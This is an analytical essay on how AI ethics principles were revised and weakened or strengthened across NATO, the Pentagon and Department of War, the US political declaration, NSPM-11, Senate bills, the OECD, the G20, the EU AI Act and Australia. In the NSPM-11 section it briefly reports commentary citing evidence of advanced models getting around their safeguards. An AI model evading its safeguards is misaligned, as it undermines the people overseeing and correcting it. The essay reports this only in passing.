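NATO seems to have stayed close to the American wording mainly for interoperability, the ability of allied forces to use their systems together. It named this as an aim of the strategy that contained its principles. If an American system passes a list of possible targets to a Dutch unit, the Dutch commander will want to know that someone tested the system to a familiar standard. In diffusion theory, adopting similar wording for this reason counts as competition.

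The United States may also have influenced other NATO members without pressuring them, since it spends far more on defence than any of them. DiMaggio and Powell would call that mild coercive isomorphism. Officials also had regular contact through the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon's AI centre launched with allied and partner nations in September 2020. Learning from American experience explains little of the spread, because the Pentagon had no results for its allies to study in 2021.

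Britain had agreed to NATO's list eight months before it published its own, so it did not need another for the sake of the alliance. Its text fits Acharya's idea of localisation better. The ministry developed its principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised mainly on civilian uses of AI, and headings such as "human-centricity" are more typical of civilian guidelines than of military ones. Both features also suggest normative isomorphism. Confirming either explanation would require the ministry's drafts and correspondence.

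### The sentence on nuclear weapons

The US government released its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and invited other states to join. After consulting them, it published a revised version in November. The declaration is not legally binding. Both versions repeat much of the Pentagon's language on bias, defined uses and testing, but the November text differs in several ways.

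| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to a decision on use | Omitted | Weaker |
| Human judgment | Staff exercise care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Staff exercise care, and training prepares users to make judgments in context | Weaker |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence military AI | "All" omitted | Weaker |
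| Protecting civilians | No measure of its own | States consider how AI could improve protection | Stronger |
| Openness | States publicly describe their commitment | States also release information about how they carry it out | Stronger |

The missing nuclear sentence was the most specific promise in the February version. It asked states to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. An AI warning to a president about incoming missiles would inform such a decision, so people would have to stay involved in the warning as well as the order to launch.

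The sentence closely followed a promise that Britain, France and the United States had already made in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so cutting it did not end American policy. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the cut removed the chance to get dozens of other governments to repeat the promise.

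The declaration gives no reason for the cut, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely reason is that most of the governments that endorsed the text have no nuclear weapons and could not have carried out the measure. Some also oppose nuclear weapons altogether and may not have wanted to endorse a sentence about how to use them properly. Another possibility is that a government with nuclear weapons objected.

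More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by early 2024, but this does not show that the cut attracted them. The United States had issued the February text on its own as an opening proposal, so nobody knows how many governments would have endorsed it unchanged. The longer list of endorsers is easier to explain by what they gained. A small state with no military AI could endorse the text, give up almost nothing and appear beside its larger partners, as theories of emulation and legitimacy predict.

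### "Responsible AI" under new management

The Pentagon began calling itself the Department of War in September 2025. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the department (Department of War, 2026). A paragraph headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", sets two conditions for the AI models that the department uses.

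- The models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth linked this to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which he said have no place in the department.
- They must be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a company's list of things that customers may not do with its product. It might forbid a customer to choose targets with a model, even where the law of war would allow it.

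Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, which were to become a main criterion in buying decisions. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. In assigning responsibility and setting deadlines, these orders are closer to operational commitments than anything in the 2020 principles.

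In 2020 the department made promises about its own conduct, including that its personnel would use judgment and that it would test its systems. In 2026 it instead set requirements for the products it buys and the companies that sell them. NATO's six principles included lawfulness alongside duties of care, testing and bias mitigation, but in the January paragraph the law is the only limit on use that a supplier may insist on.

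Under the "any lawful use" clause, the department can hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires. A commander who thinks a model is too unreliable for choosing targets can still refuse to use it that way. But the clause removes a check by someone outside the chain of command. That makes the 2020 principles more important, since they are now one of the few published limits beyond the law.

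The rest of the strategy could weaken those principles. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment". "Alignment" usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. The reliability principle, which calls for testing throughout a system's life, is not in a statute.

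The ban on ideological tuning could clash with the principle on bias. Suppose a contractor adjusts a chatbot because it writes worse references for women than for men with the same record. The adjustment reduces unintended bias, as the 2020 text requires, but the contractor might fear that the department would call it ideological. The strategy's wording covers only tuning that makes answers less truthful, so the contractor could defend the adjustment, but may avoid it rather than risk losing future contracts.

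*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to defence companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that success in bidding may come to depend partly on a supplier's willingness to support unrestricted lawful uses. It predicts tension with the safety guardrails that commercial AI companies normally apply. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to drop two limits on military use, became public within weeks.

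### Principles that nobody repealed

The strategy neither mentions the 2020 principles nor rescinds them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy also left in place the department's older policy on human control of weapons, but warned that commanders could interpret that policy differently or ignore it. Although Defense One specializes in defense, its article calls the older standard "meaningful human control", which is the British phrase. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

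The principles still seem to apply formally. In March 2026 a Department of the Air Force web page still described the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI as guided by ethical principles, though an old web page is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, which measured the Pentagon's AI projects against the Pentagon's own guidelines for a report in October. It could hardly have done so if the department had dropped them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

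Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to make all existing AI guidance fit the strategy, which could settle the matter. If the office did this openly, it would have to identify which parts of the 2020 principles still apply. It could also do it quietly by rewriting forms, training courses and contract templates while leaving the principles in place.

### The June memorandum

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and groups its policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Much of the text is about speed and access to the newest models, but the parts on assurance and accountability bring back ideas that the January strategy had pushed aside.

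| Pentagon principle, 2020 | January 2026 strategy | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The law limits use, and suppliers may not add limits | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
| Equitable | No ideological tuning | No ideological bias |
| Traceable | Measures how much staff use each system | Training on what AI can and cannot do |
| Reliable | Testing is a possible "blocker" | Systems must be reliable and robust, with rigorous testing |
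| Governable | No rule on shutdown | Staff can monitor a system and correct it |

The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions a system was not designed for. The board had wanted the same in 2019.

The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" or to censor free speech, and requires all use of AI to respect the Constitution and the laws on Americans' privacy. Most of this restates existing law. The ban on unlawful surveillance does not affect surveillance that the government believes to be lawful, which is usually the kind in dispute. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

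The memorandum's accountability rule is narrow. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations are met", and the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. If an image-recognition system abroad mistook a van for a missile launcher and people were killed, the paragraph would not clearly make anyone accountable. The memorandum's opening describes an unbroken chain of command and accountability, but presents it as a source of public trust rather than a duty.

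Commentators disagreed about whether the memorandum loosened or tightened controls on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a turn towards restraint, prompted partly by evidence of advanced models getting around their safeguards. They were comparing the memorandum with different earlier policies. It is more careful than Hegseth's strategy, but it also repealed President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the associated guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention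 nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for policy on emerging technology, is more favourable. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, he finds "more continuity than change" from the Biden policy and thinks the emphasis on human accountability is right, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the same paper that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. Nguyen would give the task to Congress.

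### The order to update the weapons directive

The memorandum required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires any AI in such weapons to be consistent with the five principles. It is one of the few binding internal rules that include them.

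The deadline prompted a good deal of advice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *Defining Autonomy*, wanted the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. On that view, a target-selection program would itself be a weapon system, even if a person released the bomb. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter that June whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

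No updated directive had come to light by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publicity, but a missed deadline seems more likely because the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public. The 2023 directive, which refers to the ethical principles, remains the latest public version.

### Congress tries to write the standard into law

While the administration was revising its policies, senators tried to put human responsibility into a statute, which a secretary cannot waive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the support of its Republican majority, added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and large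 parts to another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the directive does, and would have weapons designed so that commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then spells out much of what the directive leaves vague:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it.
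- The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- A central store must hold reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Failing to keep a record of a strike is a much easier breach to prove than a lack of "appropriate" judgment, because an investigator could ask for the record and find that it does not exist. Testing is the weak point. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the systems work against a capable enemy, but the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

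The draft also forbids the military to use AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This restores only part of the sentence dropped from the Political Declaration, because it does not cover the analysis that leads up to a launch. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly's provision would turn the 2023 directive into law and override any weaker update from the Pentagon. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to the president's conduct of the war with Iran.

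The House committee's version was much less specific. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the answers to the department. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes another bill, proposed by a bipartisan group of senators in October, that would add reporting requirements on commercial AI models in military use and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and the two chambers' versions of the defence bill differed so much that the Senate's rules could easily be narrowed in the final text.

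### A lost audience or a change of policy

One reading of the events of 2026 is that the Pentagon had adopted its principles to reassure technology workers, who later lost their influence. In 2018 Google's employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon needed such engineers, so it had good reason to appear careful. By 2026 it was instead using its buying power to put pressure on companies, and the June memorandum told agencies to end contracts with those that repeatedly acted against its policy. Keeping the word "responsible" also fits this reading, since leaders who rewrite a text for a new audience often find the old label useful. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promised the "responsible use" of AI.

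The other reading is that a new leadership changed the policy openly and deliberately, as elected governments may. Hegseth signed the strategy, gave reasons and set dates, and anyone could read the result and object. A serious argument for the change is that officials who answer to voters, rather than private companies through their terms of service, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool.

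The open-choice reading explains the strategy's requirements for suppliers well but its silence about the principles poorly. The administration can repeal a policy openly, as it did when the June memorandum expressly rescinded Biden's. Repealing the 2020 principles would have been more awkward, because Trump's own defence secretary had adopted them and the strategy praises the lead in AI that the military built in Trump's first term. By saying nothing, the administration avoided having to defend the principles or argue publicly about dropping them.

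That silence was possible partly because ignoring the text broke no law, cost no office its budget and gave outsiders no grounds to complain. By contrast, a leader who wanted to abandon a costly, well-staffed testing programme would have had to cancel it. The way the department's leaders treated the principles fits the predictions for legitimacy seeking fairly well, but the rest of the record is mixed. Auditors still use the guidelines, a Republican-led committee tried to turn the standard on human judgment into law, and within five months the White House had brought back robustness and testing.

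Which reading is right also depends on what happened below the level of the Secretary, where an office may have kept testing systems despite the strategy's omissions. The missing directive would be a good test of the leadership's intentions. If the new version still requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, the leadership will have kept them when it could have removed them.

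## From expert groups to the OECD, the G20 and European law

Europe's civilian AI principles, unlike the Pentagon's, fed into a law, but they changed from what the experts had written. In 2018 the OECD and the European Commission each asked about 50 experts to draft principles for trustworthy AI, and some people sat on both groups. The OECD's principles spread to governments as different as those of the United States and China, and are still voluntary. The Commission's guidelines led within about five years to a binding law, which bans some of the uses its experts had declined to rule out.

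### Words that China and the United States could both accept

The OECD's expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, representatives of member governments took part in the drafting alongside independent experts, and the European Commission belonged to the group. Officials who would later approve the text could therefore object while the experts were still writing it, so governments probably had less to change afterwards than the Pentagon's lawyers did. Comparing the experts' proposal with the adopted text would miss much of this bargaining.

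Governments turned the experts' proposal into a formal Recommendation, which the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted on 22 May 2019. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but the organisation expects governments that adopt one to do their best to follow it. This one has five principles for "AI actors", the people and organisations that build or run AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
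- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five further recommendations tell governments what to do about research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation.

The wording of the principles left room for governments to disagree. Because the principles are addressed to "AI actors", a state that endorses them promises little about its own conduct unless it runs AI itself. Four of the five principles also make the duty depend on the context and the "state of art". If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, one country could require the bank to give that customer its reasons, another could accept a general notice on the bank's website, and both could claim to follow the principle on transparency. The text also lists freedom, privacy, fairness and social justice without ranking them,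 so no government had to decide which comes first.

Smuha, who coordinated the Commission's expert group, points out that the OECD principles contain little detail about what following them requires in practice. The Recommendation's one check was an instruction to an OECD committee to report on its implementation within five years.

Less than three weeks after the OECD vote, ministers from the G20 group of large economies issued principles drawn from the OECD's. The G20 includes China, Russia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which had not joined the OECD Recommendation. The ministers copied the five principles almost word for word, including a call for AI actors to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". They "supported" these principles but only "took note" of the recommendations to governments, which is how diplomats acknowledge a text without agreeing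 to it. They also left out the five-year report. Later that month the G20's leaders welcomed the principles as "non-binding".

The OECD's text imposed no legal duties, so the label "non-binding" did not change any. The label probably reassured governments that nobody would hold them to the text. China could endorse "democratic values" partly because the sentence containing that phrase was about AI actors and gave no one the power to judge whether those actors complied.

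In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the European expert group's requirements with eight principles from a Chinese government committee, and also found that the same principle could mean different things. Both texts cover fairness, but the European experts wrote that AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese committee asked developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Both also cover privacy. Fung and Etienne read the Chinese principle as limiting companies but leaving the state with full access to personal data, whereas European privacy law restricts both. They trace the differences to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. This is a very broad explanation, and they acknowledge that trust in government is low in Japan, which has a similar heritage to China's.

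### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD's ministers revised the Recommendation in May 2024, five years after adopting it and 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. The table lists the main changes to the principles, using the same labels as for the Pentagon's edits.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by people | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Safeguards such as capacity for "human agency and oversight" | Ambiguous |
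| Explaining results | Information that lets the people affected understand the outcome | Similar information, but "where feasible and useful" | Weaker |
| Stopping a system | No rule | People can override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm | Stronger |
| False information | No rule | AI actors address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression | Stronger |

The rule on stopping a system is the most concrete addition, although the words "as appropriate" weaken it. The qualification on explanations probably reflects the spread of large language models, whose developers often cannot tell why a model wrote a particular sentence. It also gives companies with much simpler systems, such as loan-scoring formulas, a reason to explain less.

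"Human agency and oversight" is also the name of one of the European expert group's seven requirements, so the OECD may have borrowed the phrase from that group. European lawmakers took the AI Act's definition of an AI system almost word for word from one that the OECD had updated in November 2023. Wording from a voluntary text therefore determines which products a binding law covers.

### From ten requirements to seven

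The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave its 52 members nine months to write ethics guidelines. It also asked them for separate recommendations on policy and investment. In slides for a meeting at the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society (Metzinger, 2019). He noted that only four members were philosophers.

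The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft had five principles, which the experts took from AI4People, and ten requirements that were more practical. It had received more than 500 comments by the time the consultation ended on 1 February 2019 (European Commission, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2018). The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, had four principles and seven requirements.

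The experts reduced the ten requirements to seven mostly by merging headings. They combined privacy with data governance, robustness with safety, non-discrimination with "design for all" (making systems usable by people of any age or ability), and respect for human autonomy with human oversight. They kept accountability and transparency, and added societal and environmental well-being. They dropped the principle of beneficence, or doing good, which Smuha lists among the group's most disputed subjects.

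Some changes made the guidelines firmer or clearer. Commenters had complained that the draft confused ethics with law, which could suggest that following the guidelines was a substitute for obeying the law. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the final version defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had also aimed at trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but after the consultation the group applied its framework to all AI used in Europe, wherever its makers were based. The AI Act later covered foreign suppliers too.

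The group also dropped the worked examples its draft had promised for four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving cars, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police. These would have made the requirements much clearer. Smuha explains that the group ran out of time and instead persuaded the Commission to hold a trial of the group's assessment list, a set of questions for developers. The trial closed in December 2019, and the Commission dates the resulting self-assessment checklist to July 2020.

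### The dispute over red lines

The best-known argument about the guidelines was over "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed. Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members of the group for *No red lines*. Metzinger told them that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, had the job of defining these uses. The two men held several workshops and settled on a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

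Metzinger said that industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. DigitalEurope's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2019 Metzinger told the European Parliament that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more".

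The two published versions don't show who removed the term, because it appears in neither. The December 2018 draft already had a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI", which covers identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. These topics closely match Metzinger's list. Any earlier version with red lines was internal.

Outside evidence suggests that the group had considered the stronger term. When the draft appeared, the law firm Freshfields remarked that it "instead" addressed critical concerns. Microsoft had no seat of its own in the group, but its head of EU government affairs publicly praised the experts for presenting these uses as "concerns" rather than "red lines". *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a repost of a 2019 WIRED article, quotes the comment. It shows that Microsoft preferred the softer label, but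 not that the company caused the change.

The final guidelines are clearly weaker than the published draft in one respect. In its passage on citizens' rights, the draft said that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final version says only that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these need safeguarding. A later passage allows scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are fair and proportionate. According to Legal Futures, the final text also asks for ways to challenge and correct discriminatory scores. These are useful to someone with a bad score, but they apply only once the scoring has taken place.

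Another edit made the text stricter. The experts' draft said there was "no set way" to deal with conflicts between principles. Their final version said that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". This is a general red line that doesn't list prohibited uses. A critic could invoke it against a government that ranks people by moral character, but officials could reply that they had found an acceptable trade-off, which the deleted sentence would not have allowed.

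### The defence of the guidelines

Bonefeld-Dahl maintained that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry, and that Europe needed to avoid misuse without holding back innovation. Smuha defends the group more fully, noting that it adopted its guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did, including Metzinger. Smuha also considers it unfair to blame the experts for producing a non-binding text, since the Commission had asked for one.

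The consensus rule is a better explanation of the result than a justification for it. Naming a red line required everyone's agreement, so a determined minority could hold out for softer wording. The group's rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but supporters of red lines could not have been sure of winning one. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives when they included trade associations, which was half the group. Metzinger's account of who objected is therefore compatible with Smuha's account of the procedure that gave objections so much weight.

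The group's disputes did not always set industry against everyone else. Metzinger's partner in drafting the red lines worked for a company. The fiercest dispute was about a different section of the draft, on long-term risks such as conscious AI or systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if that section stayed. The group cut it to a footnote recording that members disagreed. Smuha adds that members' views on this subject often did not follow the interests they represented, and that they argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting.

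Conflicts of interest are hard for outsiders to check. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. It also notes that the digital rights organisation Access Now, which pushed for red lines from within the group, receives money from technology companies.

Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger calling the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but still "the best in the world on the subject". Metzinger praised their basis in European rights and found the abstract principles at least acceptable, but complained that the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, applications and case studies. The guidelines lack worked examples, which supports his complaint about case studies, although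 Smuha blames the deadline for the omission.

### What the AI Act banned

In an April 2019 article, reprinted in part in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that only the next European Commission could realistically draw red lines. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the expert group urged the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", and to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for AI with a significant effect on people's lives. Access Now thought these recommendations fell short and asked for clear red lines and enforcement.

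Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission instead published a consultation document, or White Paper, in February 2020. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports that Metzinger and a fellow member, Mark Coeckelbergh, thought the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, with a short list of banned uses. Parliament and the member governments lengthened the list during the negotiations. The table shows what happened to the subjects in the 2018 draft.

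| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Government should "never" do it systematically | Needs a clear justification and a way to challenge scores | Banned for public and private bodies if it leads to unfair or unrelated penalties |
| Identifying people | Strong concern if the law does not clearly allow it | A critical concern | Live facial recognition by police in public banned, with exceptions |
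| Covert AI | People must always know they are dealing with a machine | Much the same | A duty to tell people, with no ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | Much the same | Military systems exempt |
| Long-term risks | A disputed section | A footnote | Duties to assess and reduce risk for the most capable general-purpose models |

The Act also bans some uses not on Metzinger's list, such as using software to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

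Metzinger's side therefore won on citizen scoring and partly on facial recognition. Police can still use live facial recognition to look for a missing child or a suspect in certain serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack. He lost outright on autonomous weapons, because the Act does not apply to systems built or used only for military purposes.

The bans probably got through between 2021 and 2024 because the European Parliament decides by majority and the member governments can pass a law like this one without unanimity. Companies opposed to a ban could still lobby, but they could no longer block it by withholding consent.

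Companies lobbied hard. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that they weakened safety duties and won exemptions for important products. The same group's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, concluded that companies had largely prevented requirements for the models behind products such as ChatGPT. That conclusion was premature, because the final Act, which negotiators agreed on a few weeks later, included duties for those models.

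### What happened to the seven requirements

The seven requirements ended up with less legal force than the bans. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add an article to the Act that would have applied six of them to every AI system, without a separate heading for accountability. The article would have required companies only to make their "best efforts". Negotiators dropped it, and the seven now appear in recital 27 as "non-binding ethical principles". A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. Recital 27 encourages companies and standards bodies to take the principles into account and suggests them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

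Much of the content of the seven requirements survives elsewhere in the Act, under different names and for fewer systems. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, must manage risks, check their data, keep records, inform the organisations that use the system, provide for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Each of these duties closely resembles one of the seven requirements. Societal and environmental well-being has no matching duty, only voluntary codes.

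Suppliers of high-risk software must therefore follow a detailed version of the guidelines, which authorities can enforce. A company whose chatbot recommends films must tell people that they are talking to a machine, but little else applies to it apart from the recital.

### Whether the guidelines prepared the law or delayed it

Metzinger accused companies of ethics washing, by which he meant using ethical debate to delay or prevent regulation. The expert group is an unusually good case for testing this charge, because a law followed and its proposers explained where its contents came from.

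There is strong evidence that the expert group's guidelines prepared the way for the law's requirements. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived the duties for high-risk AI from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The Commission could also cite the trial when companies argued that the duties were impractical.

There is also some evidence of delay, though it is thinner. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. This suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The interruption seems to have delayed the group's policy recommendations by only a few weeks, since they were planned for May 2019 and published on 26 June.

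The cause of the longer gap, from the recommendations to the proposal of April 2021, is harder to identify. The Commission spent part of it on the White Paper, a public consultation and an assessment of the law's likely effects, steps it would normally have needed even without ethics guidelines. A critic who blames the guidelines would need evidence that officials were ready to legislate earlier and held back because the voluntary text existed. Smuha replies that the Commission never paused other regulation while the experts worked, and that existing laws already applied to AI.

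The guidelines contributed much less to the bans. They dropped the one sentence that read like a ban, and the policy recommendations were only for the Commission to explore rules on the same subjects. The public argument may have helped more than the text. Metzinger's complaint appeared in the press within days of the guidelines, though nobody has shown that it changed a particular official's mind. Access Now used the guidelines' publication to call on the Commission to set red lines.

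### The postponed duties

The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine those makers. The main duties for high-risk systems were also due to start that month, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

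Pressure to weaken the Act began before most of it applied. Meyer (2025) reported in March 2025 that lawmakers who helped write it feared the EU would dilute its rules in response to lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Negotiators for Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026, aiming to change the law before the original deadline in August. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

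The missing standards justify some delay, because a small firm that makes recruitment software cannot easily prove that its data are good enough when nobody has settled how to measure this. But companies wrote much of the technical input to those standards, so slow work on them also benefits firms that would rather not comply. Because of the delay, suppliers have until at least December 2027 to meet the binding versions of requirements that all 52 experts endorsed in 2019, while the bans, on which the expert group could not agree, already bind companies.

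Campaigners have since taken the idea of red lines beyond Europe. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the organisation helped present at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. A UN agreement on red lines would need the consent of governments that accepted the G20's principles partly because they were non-binding.

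## How Australia, India and US civilian agencies rewrote their principles

Europe turned part of its experts' guidelines into law. Australia proposed something similar but did not go ahead, India decided it did not need a separate AI law, and the White House set binding rules only for federal agencies. Australia, India and the US also rewrote their principles, often making them shorter.

A text can lose values, duties or only words when it is shortened. Suppose a city cuts its AI policy from ten pages to two. It may have removed fairness altogether, kept fairness but dropped the requirement to test for it, or only merged sections that repeated each other. The page count is the same in all three cases, so a reader has to check for each loss separately.

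### Two Australian principles that disappeared

In April 2019 Australia's Data61 proposed eight principles in *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper for the federal industry department. The department took comments until the end of May and published its own list, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2019), in November. That list also has eight headings, but two of the draft's headings are missing and two are new.

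| Subject | Data61's draft, April 2019 | Official headline text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Benefits to people must exceed the costs | AI should benefit individuals, society and the environment | Ambiguous |
| Harm | AI must not be designed to harm or deceive people | No heading | Weaker |
| Law | AI must comply with all relevant laws | No heading | Weaker |
| Privacy | AI must keep private data protected and confidential | AI should respect privacy rights and data protection | Ambiguous |
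| Fairness | AI must not cause unfair discrimination, and training data needs particular attention | AI should be inclusive and should not cause unfair discrimination | Ambiguous |
| Transparency | People must know when an algorithm affects them | People should be able to understand when AI "significantly" affects them | Weaker |
| Contestability | People must be able to challenge an algorithm that affects them | They should be able to if it "significantly" affects them | Weaker |
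| Accountability | People answer for an algorithm's impacts, even unintended ones | People answer for outcomes, and human oversight should be possible | Ambiguous |
| Human-centred values | No heading | AI should respect human rights, diversity and autonomy | Stronger |
| Reliability | No heading | AI should work reliably for its intended purpose | Stronger |

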